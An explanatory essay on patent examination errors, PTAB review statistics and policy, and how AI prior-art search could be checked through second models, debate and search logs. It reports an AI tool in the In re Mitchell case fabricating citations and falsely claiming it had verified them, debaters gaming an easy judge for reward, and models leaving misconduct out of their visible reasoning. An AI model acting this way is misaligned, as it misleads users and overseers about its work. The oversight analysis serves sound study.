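According to the USPTO's *PTAB Appeal Statistics* (2026), the Patent Trial and Appeal Board decided 3,563 appeals from applicants between October 2025 and May 2026. It upheld the examiner completely in 59.9% of them and reversed the examiner completely in 31.7%. The average wait at the board had fallen from 13.5 months to 6.6 in a year. A reversal rate of nearly a third suggests that the judges don't simply approve examiners' decisions, but it isn't the error rate of all rejections, because applicants choose which ones to appeal. These appeals rarely expose cases where a search missed relevant prior art and found nothing, because applicants have no reason to contest that result.

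Inter partes review is the main US procedure for exposing such mistakes after the grant. JD Supra's *Trial Statistics Trends at the PTAB* gives the outcomes of 1,470 petitions, mostly for inter partes review, in fiscal year 2025:

| Outcome | Petitions |
|---|---|
| The office refused to start a review | 644 |
| The parties settled | 368 |
| The board cancelled all the claims at issue | 250 |
| The board cancelled some of them | 75 |
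| The board upheld all of them | 62 |
| The owner gave up or the board dismissed the case | 71 |

Challengers won outright in 65% of the cases the board decided, but in only 17% of all petitions. By November 2025, the federal appeals court for patents had fully affirmed about 75% of the inter partes reviews that came before it and fully reversed or vacated 12%, according to the law firm Finnegan. But that court defers to the board on questions of fact, so its agreement isn't entirely independent evidence that the board was right.

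Few patents go through these procedures. Challengers filed 1,433 petitions in fiscal year 2025, while the office grants around 365,000 patents a year, or roughly 255 for every petition. In Europe, opponents challenge only a few percent of patents, and most of those are revoked or narrowed.

### Why "40% invalid" isn't an error rate

About 40% of the patents that companies challenge in federal courts turn out to be invalid, according to a study cited by GAO. GAO adds that the challenged patents are few and may not represent the rest.

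Suppose an office has granted 10,000 patents, and courts have ruled on 100 of them and found 40 invalid. If 460 of the other 9,900 are also invalid, the overall rate is 5%, and if 5,960 are, it is 60%. The court record is the same in both cases. This is the selective-labels problem again, since only the disputed patents get a verdict.

Even the direction of the bias is hard to know. Owners may avoid suing over patents they know to be weak, and companies accused under a strong patent tend to settle, which leaves the uncertain cases for the judge. Valuable patents also attract more thorough searches, so their flaws are more likely to be found. However, a patent can survive in court because the evidence against it was good but not "clear and convincing". Courts also invalidate patents for unclear claims or ineligible subject matter, which are unrelated to missed prior art.

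In the German cases that Joachim Henkel and Hans Zischka studied for *How Many Patents Are Truly Valid?* (2019), the court cancelled about three quarters of the patents at least in part. They estimate that unchallenged patents would do about as badly, though this estimate depends on assumptions about which patents people challenge.

### How often new documents decide the case

The best-known evidence on which documents defeat granted patents is old. John Allison and Mark Lemley's *Empirical Evidence on the Validity of Litigated Patents* (1998) covers 300 patents whose validity US courts had ruled on; the courts found 46% invalid. Challengers did better with prior art that wasn't on the patent's list of references than with prior art that was. This fits the view that missed documents are a large part of the problem. If challengers mostly won with documents that the examiner had already read,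 the problem would be examiners' judgment, and better searches wouldn't help much. The comparison is imperfect because examiners may see documents that they don't list, and challengers choose which documents to rely on.

The new documents also included some that no examiner could have found. Stephen Yelderman's *Prior Art in the District Court* (2019) found that many court rulings of obviousness relied on prior art that would have been difficult or impossible to find at the time of the invention. A better search tool wouldn't have prevented those mistaken grants.

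The US patent office's trial statistics don't separate challengers' wins based on new documents from those based on documents already in the file. But since November 2025 the office has invited challengers to explain how they found their prior art, to help improve examiners' own searches. The USPTO (2026) says these voluntary declarations may list the databases, search terms and filters used, and how long the search took. A declaration counts in favour of starting a review, especially if it reveals a way of searching that examiners rarely use.

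The declaration is one of the more promising ideas in the system because it records how somebody found a document that an examiner had missed. An office that saw twenty declarations about hardware catalogues could start searching them. But the declarations can't show how often examiners miss documents, because a challenger that spends 300 hours searching and finds nothing usually files no petition, and the office never learns of the search. Those failed searches would be the best available evidence that some verdicts of "nothing found" were right.

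### Peer-to-Patent

Peer-to-Patent asked the public for prior art before a patent was granted, when overlooking a document costs least to correct. Beth Noveck, a professor at New York Law School, came up with the project, and the school ran it with the US patent office from June 2007. It first covered software and related inventions. Applicants volunteered, and in return the office examined their applications sooner.

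Each application went on a public website for about four months. Anyone could sign up, discuss the claims, upload earlier documents and explain which part of a claim each document described. Participants also rated one another's submissions, and the project sent the ten best to the examiner, who made the decision alone.

More than 2,000 people signed up in the first year. Examiners relied on the public's documents in 9 of the first 23 decisions on participating applications, and after two years they had used them to reject claims in 18 applications. That is a good record for unpaid volunteers, but with only 23 decisions, the 95% range for the share runs from about 20% to 60%. Some of the rejections might also have happened anyway, because no second examiner worked on the same applications without the volunteers' documents. The figures are also little help in judging applications for which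 the public found nothing. If only three people read an application about door closers and none of them knew the trade, their failure to find anything is weak evidence that no prior art exists.

The first pilot stopped taking applications in June 2009. A second one, open to more technologies, ran from October 2010 to September 2011, but the office didn't make it permanent. Congress instead created the third-party submissions in the table, which opened in 2012. They cover far more applications and don't need the applicant's consent, but no website gathers volunteers and directs them to a claim, so they depend on people who are already watching for applications.

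A competitor who is watching may also prefer to wait before submitting a good document, a choice that volunteers with no product to protect don't face. If the examiner misreads the document and grants the patent anyway, the document becomes harder to use later, because the USPTO expects a challenger who relies on prior art from the original examination to show that the office made a material error.

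### Harder to get a review since 2025

A petition for inter partes review has to show a reasonable likelihood of success against at least one claim. Even then, the patent office can refuse to start a review for other reasons, which is called a discretionary denial. Panels of the board's judges used to decide both whether a petition met the standard and whether to deny it on discretionary grounds. In March 2025 the acting director took over the decisions on discretionary denial, and by April 2026 the director's office had issued more than 600 such decisions.

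One reason the patent office gives for denying challenges is a doctrine called "settled expectations", under which an owner whose patent has been in force for several years can expect it to stay in force. WilmerHale's *PTAB/USPTO Update* (2025) reports that in November 2025, after the federal appeals court had upheld the office's discretionary denials, companies asked the court to rule on this doctrine in particular.

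On October 17, 2025, the new director, John Squires, took over the decisions on the merits as well. The office cited efficiency and consistency. Squires also wanted to end the perception that a self-interested board was "filling its own docket", according to IPWatchdog's *Squires Takes Over All IPR Institution Decisions in Memo to PTAB Judges* (2025). The panels had written long opinions, but Squires issued brief notices. In *First Decisions Released Under New Director Institution Process*, the law firm Banner Witcoff reported concern that outsiders could no longer see the reasons for the decisions.

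The office proposed a rule the same day that would go further. Crouch (2025), in *All Quiet on the PTAB Front*, lists three situations in which it would bar a review:

- another proceeding has already found the claims valid;
- a parallel case will probably reach a decision on validity first;
- the challenger won't promise to give up its novelty and obviousness arguments elsewhere.

There would be an exception for extraordinary circumstances, and companies could still contest a patent in court.

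The share of petitions that led to a review fell from 68% in fiscal year 2024 to 50% in fiscal year 2025 and 37% in October and November 2025, according to Johnson's *PTAB Statistics Through Two Months of FY 2026*. Monthly rates were lowest from July to September 2025, at 20% to 27%, before Squires took over. The drop was also uneven across fields. A version of the same report on Mondaq gives an October and November rate of 67% for biotechnology and drugs but 27% for electronics and computing. Challengers filed only 161 petitions in those two months, a pace of 966 a year. The percentages understate the change because companies that expect a refusal don't file.

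Even a successful petition became less secure. In *Squires' Institution Flips Are Increasing Uncertainty At PTAB*, Kass (2026) counted 24 reviews that Squires first allowed to proceed to the merits but later decided should have been denied.

There is a serious case for some limits on repeated challenges. The Council for Innovation Promotion, which campaigns for strong patents, argues in *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026) that owners have to defend the same patent repeatedly. More than 80% of inter partes reviews run alongside a lawsuit in which the same company disputes the patent's validity, and 54% of petitions are one of several against the same patent. A win applies only to that challenger and its allies, so the owner has to pay for another defense when someone else files. Repeated challenges can also increase the risk that a valid patent is wrongly cancelled. If each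 challenge had an independent 10% chance of this error, a valid patent facing five challenges would be cancelled 41% of the time.

But a limit on repeated challenges wouldn't have to protect a patent from its *first* challenge, and settled expectations can do exactly that.

IPWatchdog's *Issa Hesitant to Renew USPTO Fee-Setting Authority Amid PTAB Changes* reports that members of Congress raised other objections at a House hearing on September 2, 2026, about whether to renew the office's power to set its own fees. Darrell Issa, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, said the office was "undercutting" the purpose of the 2011 law that created these reviews by turning petitions away without considering their merits, and suggested that Congress could withhold a longer renewal. Morgan Reed, who represents small and midsize technology companies, said the denials could leave them with no way to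 bring doubtful patents before the board's judges. Reed also warned that generative AI would make it cheaper to file large numbers of applications.

Melissa Wasserman, who studied examiners' time with Frakes, said that application fees cover only about half the cost of examination, and that the office makes up the difference with fees that owners pay after the grant. That could create pressure to grant more patents when money is short. David Kappos, a former director of the office and a board member of C4IP, replied that Congress should renew the power for seven or eight years and deal with the disputes over reviews separately. He also said that Congress had meant the reviews to replace lawsuits, not to run alongside them. Hank Johnson, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, called Issa's concerns "partisan".

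Squires has since returned some of the power to the board's judges, who from November 16, 2026 again decide whether a petition is strong enough on the merits (Quinn, 2026, *Squires Returns Merits-Based Institution to PTAB Judges*). The proposed rule was still not final in mid-October. White House officials had held dozens of meetings with supporters and opponents, according to Law360's *USPTO Plan To Limit AIA Reviews Is In White House's Hands*.

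### Rational ignorance

Lemley's *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001) gives the best argument for tolerating weak first verdicts. Owners take fewer than 2% of patents to court, and only about 5% are ever litigated or licensed for royalties. Because nobody can tell in advance which ones those will be, a thorough search for every application would spend most of the money on patents that never affect anyone. Lemley concludes that the office is right to limit its first search, since it is cheaper to wait and look hard at the few patents that do affect someone.

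People tend to forget the second half of Lemley's argument, that courts shouldn't defer much to the patent office's decision if the office looks only briefly. US law requires courts to defer heavily. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2011 that challengers need clear and convincing evidence, even when the examiner never saw the document they rely on. Inter partes review offered a lower standard of proof, so making it harder to obtain weakens the case for quick examination. The settled-expectations doctrine weakens that case further because it counts the years a patent goes unchallenged in the owner's favour. Under rational ignorance, nobody looks closely at a patent until it matters, which may take ten years.

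An invented example shows how later checks could miss most of the harmful mistakes. Suppose the office grants 1,000 patents by mistake, and 50 of them ever cost anyone money. In 20 of those cases, a company asks for a review instead of paying or changing its product. If the office starts a review for 68% of petitions and the board cancels the patent in 80% of those reviews, the board corrects about 11 mistakes. If the office starts reviews for only 37%, the board corrects about 6. Courts will catch a few more. Lemley is right that the 950 harmless mistakes don't matter much, but about 40 of the 50 harmful ones would remain in force.

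In *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019), Frakes and Wasserman challenged Lemley's argument using the same cost-benefit approach. Lemley had to assume how much examination would improve with more time, whereas they estimated the improvement from data. As mentioned earlier, they estimated that extra hours would save more than they cost. That estimate leaves out some of the harm, such as products that companies drop because of a patent nobody has tested.

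If AI makes a good additional search cost only a few dollars, there is much less reason to reserve such searches for important patents. Challengers can also search more cheaply. But applicants can use AI to draft more applications, as Reed warned, and a cheap search that misses the same documents as the examiner's only makes a patent look more thoroughly checked.

### Mistakes that nobody contests

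Some harmful patents granted by mistake survive because challenging them isn't worth the cost to any one company. Joseph Farrell and Robert Merges explained in *Incentives to Challenge and Defend Patents* (2004) that a company that gets a patent cancelled also frees all its competitors from it, but pays the full cost of the challenge itself.

Suppose the owner of the closure-assembly patent asks 100 small door shops for $30,000 each, and a review would cost $400,000. Each shop does better by paying, so the owner collects $3 million on a patent that a single challenge might have cancelled. The shops could share the cost of a review, but they would first have to find one another, and each would prefer that the others paid.

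Large companies may not challenge patents either. Farrell and Merges point out that when all the competitors in a market pay the same royalty on each unit, they can pass much of it on to their customers, who pay without knowing that the patent exists. In industries where every company holds thousands of doubtful patents, each may also hesitate to argue for a strict standard that would endanger its own patents.

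Other mistakes remain because the parties settle. A challenger that finds a decisive document can use it to get a cheap licence and then drop the case. The petition is public, so the next company can read about the document, but it has to start a new challenge. A company that gave up on a product after reading a patent is not counted in any statistics.

Mistaken refusals can go uncontested too. An inventor who has run out of money can't pay a lawyer to appeal, even if the refusal was clearly wrong. This probably explains some of the withdrawals that van Pottelsberghe and Petit classified as economic.

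These mistakes mostly harm small companies, scattered customers and people outside the market. An AI tool judged by its appeals could therefore look better in fields with many small firms than in the drug industry, where a single claim can be worth billions.

### What a challenger needs to see

An applicant contesting a rejection needs the cited document and the passages that supposedly describe each part of the claim.

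A competitor who doubts a nothing-found verdict is in a different position. Proof that the search was poor won't cancel a patent, since the challenger has to produce a document that defeats the claim. The search record is useful at an earlier stage, when the company is deciding whether another search is worth the money and where to look. For an AI search, the record would have to include:

- the text that the tool started from, and any changes the examiner made to it;
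- the collections it searched and the dates they covered;
- the version of the model, and the results as it ranked them;
- which results the examiner opened, and what the closest one lacked;
- how often the tool finds planted documents for similar claims.

If a maker of door closers read that the tool had searched for "pivotable barrier member" in patents published since 1976, it would know to search older patents for the trade term "door check". If the record instead showed several searches using the trade's own terms, and the tool had found a high share of the relevant patents planted to test it, the company might decide not to pay for another search.

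The record has to include the AI search results because they may be impossible to reproduce. Anyone can rerun a Boolean query, but a similarity search can return a different list after the developer updates the model. The USPTO could publish most of this record without the code or training data, although applicants might use it to tailor their wording to the tool. The office already asks challengers which databases and search terms they used and how many hours they spent searching, and it could publish the same details about its own AI searches.

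Such a record could also hurt the challenger. If the tool ranked the old door-check patent 40th and the examiner never opened it, the owner might still argue that the office had already considered the document, so the challenger must now show a material error. The USPTO accepts that a very long list of references from the applicant weighs against refusing a review on this ground. It should treat a long list from a machine the same way, and the record should state which documents a person read.

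## One AI checking another

Having a second AI review the first one's work costs far less than a human spot check or a legal challenge. How much it helps depends on whether the second AI overlooks the same things as the first, as a patent attorney in San Francisco discovered in 2025.

### In re Mitchell

Brian Mitchell represented Magpul, a maker of firearms accessories, in a lawsuit over patents on ammunition magazines. In such cases, the court must decide what disputed words in the claims mean. Each side supports its proposed meanings with passages from the *intrinsic record*, which is the patent plus the patent office's correspondence with the applicant. Mitchell's chart covered 10 terms and gave 48 citations, according to Law360's *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI*. Two of the 22 citations to the patents' descriptions were real, and none of the 26 to the correspondence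 were.

Mitchell told the judge that he had uploaded the record to an AI tool and asked it to find supporting passages, confirm that the quotations were verbatim, and double-check its work. The tool replied that it had done both checks. He then had a second AI tool review the output, but it missed the false citations and, in his words, "compounded the problem". Magpul and Mission First Tactical's *Joint Status Report* (2025), filed ten days earlier, had said more mildly that the cross-check failed to identify "the extent of the problem".

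The accounts also differ on how much of the chart came from AI. Kline (2026), in *In re Mitchell*, describes one tool drafting the proposed meanings and a second reviewing them. The status report blames AI only for the citations and says the meanings were based on the patents and the correspondence.

The other side's lawyers noticed false citations for two of the terms. Mitchell then checked the whole chart and sent out a corrected version the next day. The ruling in *In re Mitchell* came from the patent office, which disciplines patent attorneys, not from the court. On August 27, 2026, the office posted an order publicly reprimanding Mitchell, as Nikolaidis (2026) reports in *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order*.

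Quotations are easy to check, and an ordinary program could have searched the record for each quoted passage and listed any it didn't find. It's unclear whether the second AI had the record, and if it saw only the chart, it couldn't have checked the quotations. The opposing lawyers had the record and a strong motive to check the quotations against it, but a competitor who doubts a nothing-found verdict has no specific page to check.

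### When a second checker helps

Suppose two checkers each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, 9% of errors (30% × 30%) get past both. But some errors are hard for everyone, so misses tend to be correlated. A correlation of 0 means one checker's misses don't help predict the other's, and a correlation of 1 means both miss exactly the same errors.

To see what a given correlation does, count each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. If a checker misses a share *m* of errors, its average is *m* and its variance is m(1 − m). The covariance of the two checkers is the share of errors that both miss, minus *m*², the share they would both miss if they were independent. The correlation *c* is the covariance divided by the variance:

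c = (share both miss − m²) / (m(1 − m))

Solving for the share that both miss gives:

share both miss = m² + c × m(1 − m)

With *m* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.6, that is 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.21 = 0.216, or about 22%.

| Correlation between misses | Both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 56% |
| 0.4 | 17% | 42% |
| 0.6 | 22% | 28% |
| 0.8 | 26% | 14% |
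| 1 | 30% | 0% |

The last column equals (1 − m)(1 − c), where m is the second checker's miss rate and c is the correlation between the two checkers' misses. At a correlation of 0.6, a second checker that catches 70% of errors on its own catches only 28% of those that get past the first. Testing the second checker alone would measure only the 70% figure.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general version for checkers with different miss rates:

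share both miss = m₁m₂ + c × √(m₁(1 − m₁)) × √(m₂(1 − m₂))

This version is useful for choosing a second checker. Suppose the first checker misses 30% of errors. One candidate for the second misses 20% and has a correlation of 0.5 with the first, while the other misses 40% and has a correlation of only 0.2. Paired with the first checker, the 20% candidate leaves about 15% of errors undetected and the 40% candidate about 16%. The more accurate candidate is therefore slightly better here, although its mistakes are more like the first checker's.

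### How often language models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second set of answers, from 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

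The 60% is how often the two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, so it isn't the *c* in the formula. A nothing-found verdict can be wrong in only one way, so the relevant figure is how often both models are wrong, which the 60% doesn't measure.

Kohli (2026) measured *c* directly in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The models were wrong 28% to 36% of the time, and the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, ranging from 0.16 to 0.60. By the formula, both models in a typical pair would be wrong on about 19% of the items, compared with 11% if their errors were independent. The 0.6 in the example above is at the top of the measured range.

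Kohli also converted the correlation into a number of independent votes:

independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For *k* = 9 judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more such judges would never raise this above about 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time, whereas a unanimous answer from nine independent judges would almost never be wrong.

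These figures may slightly exaggerate the problem. The correct answers were the majority views of 100 people, and a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But ambiguity can't explain all of them. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.28 between models' answers even on simple statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", where the answer key contains hardly any mistakes.

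A common precaution is to use models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by measuring how often two models both accepted a false statement, using 15 models from five families. They used *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models accepted 8.9% of the false statements, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type, the rate was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% against 8.4%. Using a different family therefore reduced shared errors by at most about one percentage point. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so anyone choosing a second model should test the specific pair.

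### Why one dissenter can be enough

Another common precaution is to ask many models and take a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tried this with 15 models. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, but the best single model was right 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer in 87% of cases on average, so a shared misconception often won the vote. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but nobody could tell which one.

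In a prior-art search, somebody can often check an AI's answer. If 14 tools report nothing and the fifteenth returns the old door-check patent, the examiner can read the patent and disregard the other 14 results. An office that runs several tools should therefore review whatever any of them finds, even if most find nothing. Extra searches are more valuable than extra opinions, provided that some of the searches find different documents.

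Contradictions can also expose shared mistakes without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of statements of which exactly one was true. If two models each accept both statements, they must share a mistake. An examiner could try this on a document the search returned by separately asking two tools whether the document describes every part of the claim and whether it lacks at least one.

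But tools can be consistent and wrong. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the statements that a typical pair jointly accepted were false, and contradictions could prove only 2% to 11%. The method also needs a document to ask about, so it can't reveal one that neither tool found.

In all of these experiments, models judged questions they were given. Search tools can also miss the same documents for other reasons. Two models from different companies will both miss the seed merchant's catalogue if they search the same collection of patents, and both may miss the door check if they start from the applicant's words. There seems to be no published measurement of *c* for prior-art agents.

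A patent office could measure it with the planted cases described earlier. Suppose it runs two tools on 200 claims known to have defeating prior art. Each tool misses 60 claims, and both miss the same 43, or 21.5% of the total. Then *c* is about 0.6, and the second tool adds only 17 finds to the first tool's 140. The office could then give the second tool different collections to search, or a plain description of the invention written by somebody who knows the trade, and see whether the number of shared misses falls. It should also keep the first tool's results from the second, because sharing them would make the two searches look more complete than they are, as shared reports do with human searches.

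### Ordering the second model to disagree

In *debate*, a second AI model argues for the opposite answer instead of being asked whether it agrees with the first, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. The hope is that a judge who couldn't work out the answer alone can still follow an argument about it, because each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

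Early experiments compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. The researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters, according to a summary of 2023 and 2024 experiments in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). When the consultants were human, many of the judges' errors happened because the consultant hid the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 finding that judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

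Beating consultancy is a fairly low bar, since the judge hears only one side, which is wrong half the time. Later experiments were harder tests. In 2025, researchers tested how well weaker models could oversee stronger ones in four games, including debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate did best for a given gap in skill, but that success rates in all four games fell as the stronger model improved. The 2026 paper's own experiment is about training, and debate helped, as the title indicates. A weaker judge is given a problem and a stronger model's answer, sometimes with a critic's argument, and has to decide whether the answer deserves a reward.

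*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. People and weaker models judged debates about 10 scientific and technological discoveries. The researchers accounted for each judge's prior beliefs, because a judge who already knows the answer makes debate look more effective than it is. Debate improved people's judgments, especially when they were less sure at the start, but the results for the models were mixed. In one analysis, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%.

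Neither change is strong evidence. The rise is barely significant at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.044), and the fall isn't significant (*p* = 0.068). Both models were also right about 85% of the time before the debate, which left little room for improvement, and both are well behind today's best models. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that debate will work equally well when a cheap model replaces the human judge. Ten discoveries are too few to show how either kind of judge would do on patents.

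### A debate over the closure assembly

Take the "closure assembly" that is really a door check. One agent has to argue that the claim is new, the other that it isn't, and the judge knows nothing about door hardware. The debate might go like this:

1. The "not new" side offers the patent on a jar with a pivotable closure and a resilient seal.
2. The "new" side points out that the jar contains no viscous medium and nothing that slows the lid. The judge looks and agrees.
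3. The "not new" side searches again in plainer words and finds the old door-check patent. It quotes a passage for each part of the claim: the door, the spring, the oil, and the oil keeping the door from slamming.
4. The "new" side objects that the patent never mentions "angular velocity". The other side replies that a door that doesn't slam is one that turns more slowly at the end.

The judge can follow all of this without having heard of a door check. The "not new" side needs only one such document to win, whatever else it offered before. The "new" side cannot win this way, because no document can show that no such document exists.

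If the "not new" side never gets past the jar, the judge has to decide what its failure is worth. Suppose half of all such claims have defeating prior art, and the office's first search, which found nothing, had a 70% chance of finding it. The chance that the claim isn't new is then 23%. Now the "not new" side searches too, also with a 70% chance of success, and finds nothing:

| Correlation with the first search's misses | Chance that defeating prior art exists |
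|---|---|
| 0 | 8% |
| 0.6 | 18% |
| 1 | 23% |

In the last row, the debater is effectively the same tool as before, so its silence adds nothing. The judge can't use the transcript to tell the three cases apart, because the side arguing that the invention is new will sound equally confident in each.

The experiments on discoveries are a poor guide to the patent debate, where the side arguing "not new" may be right but have no evidence to present. In the experiments, one side always had the correct answer to defend and could use whatever it knew to support it.

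The debater also needs a reason to keep searching. If training rewards it for winning and the judge is easy to impress, presenting the jar well may earn more reward than running another fifty queries. One remedy is to include claims with known prior art among the debates and reward the "not new" side for finding it. Its success rate on those claims would also help the judge estimate how strongly finding nothing on another claim suggests that the claim is new. The debater should be free to admit that it found nothing, since forcing it to argue anyway would reward dubious combinations of documents, some of which would persuade a judge to refuse a good claim.

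### Arguments too long to check

One objection to debate is that a dishonest debater could make an argument so long that nobody can find the flaw. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who reads 50 at random has a 5% chance of seeing the false one. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but not know which step to attack, and to the judge this looks much like having no answer.

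The usual reply is that the debaters can narrow the dispute, but this works only if the honest side can tell which half of the argument contains the flaw. The honest side names that half, the two sides argue about it, and then they divide it again. Ten rounds are enough to reduce 1,000 steps to one, which the judge can check.

A second reply is mathematical. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2024) proved guarantees for forms of debate in which one side is dishonest. But the human's role in such proofs differs from that of someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer, which is how most people use AI.

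A third reply is to put the burden on whoever makes the long argument. The judge disregards any argument that the debater can't break into steps the judge can check. Patent law comes close to this rule for novelty, which only a single document can defeat. An argument for obviousness needs a reason for each combination of documents, which gives a debater more room to hide a weak step. Under this rule, some correct conclusions would lose because only long arguments support them.

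"Nothing found" is one of those conclusions. A full argument for it would need a separate step for every document in existence, showing that the document doesn't defeat the claim. The "not new" side needs to identify only one false step, but narrowing won't help it, because it can't tell which half of the world's documents contains the door check until it has found the door check. Under a strict burden rule, no claim could ever count as new. Patent offices avoid this by putting the burden on the "not new" side, and so accept that some of the claims they grant aren't new.

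### Search logs and visible reasoning

If a judge can't check an AI agent's conclusion, records of the agent's work might help. The software that runs the search can log every query and every document the agent opened. The model may also write out its reasoning as it works, and people can read that text for signs of mistakes or misconduct.

The log is more trustworthy than the model's own report, as long as the model can't edit it. Mitchell's first tool reported that it had double-checked the quotations, but that report was just more text from the same tool. A log kept by separate software could have shown whether it had opened the record a second time. An ordinary program can make the same comparison for patents. If an agent reports that it considered 40 patents and the log shows that it opened 12, the examiner knows that it read at most the titles and abstracts of the other 28.

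In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that the written reasoning of frontier models is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing, and that no other method can yet fully replace it. The reasoning is therefore still worth reading, though it leaves things out. A note such as "the jar patent has no viscous medium" is useful because the examiner can open the jar patent and check. A note that the search was thorough is only an opinion, and the absence of stated doubt is even weaker evidence, because a model may have had grounds for doubt that it never wrote down.

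The same applies when one AI reads another's reasoning to look for misconduct. If the checker finds none, there may have been none, the other model may have kept it out of the text, or the checker may have missed it. If the two models share blind spots, the checker is more likely to have missed it than its test scores indicate.

The patent office can also rerun the queries in a search log to test whether they reach the right field. Suppose it keeps a list of 20 old patents on door closers that defeated other claims. It reruns the logged queries for the closure assembly and counts how many of the 20 they return. If they return only 2, the search was in the wrong place, and the examiner should distrust the verdict even though none of the 20 may bear on this claim. If they return 18, the queries at least reached the right field. As with planted cases, 18 out of 20 overstates the chance of finding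 an obscure document. But the test takes minutes and measures the search in question, whereas an average recall figure describes searches on other claims.
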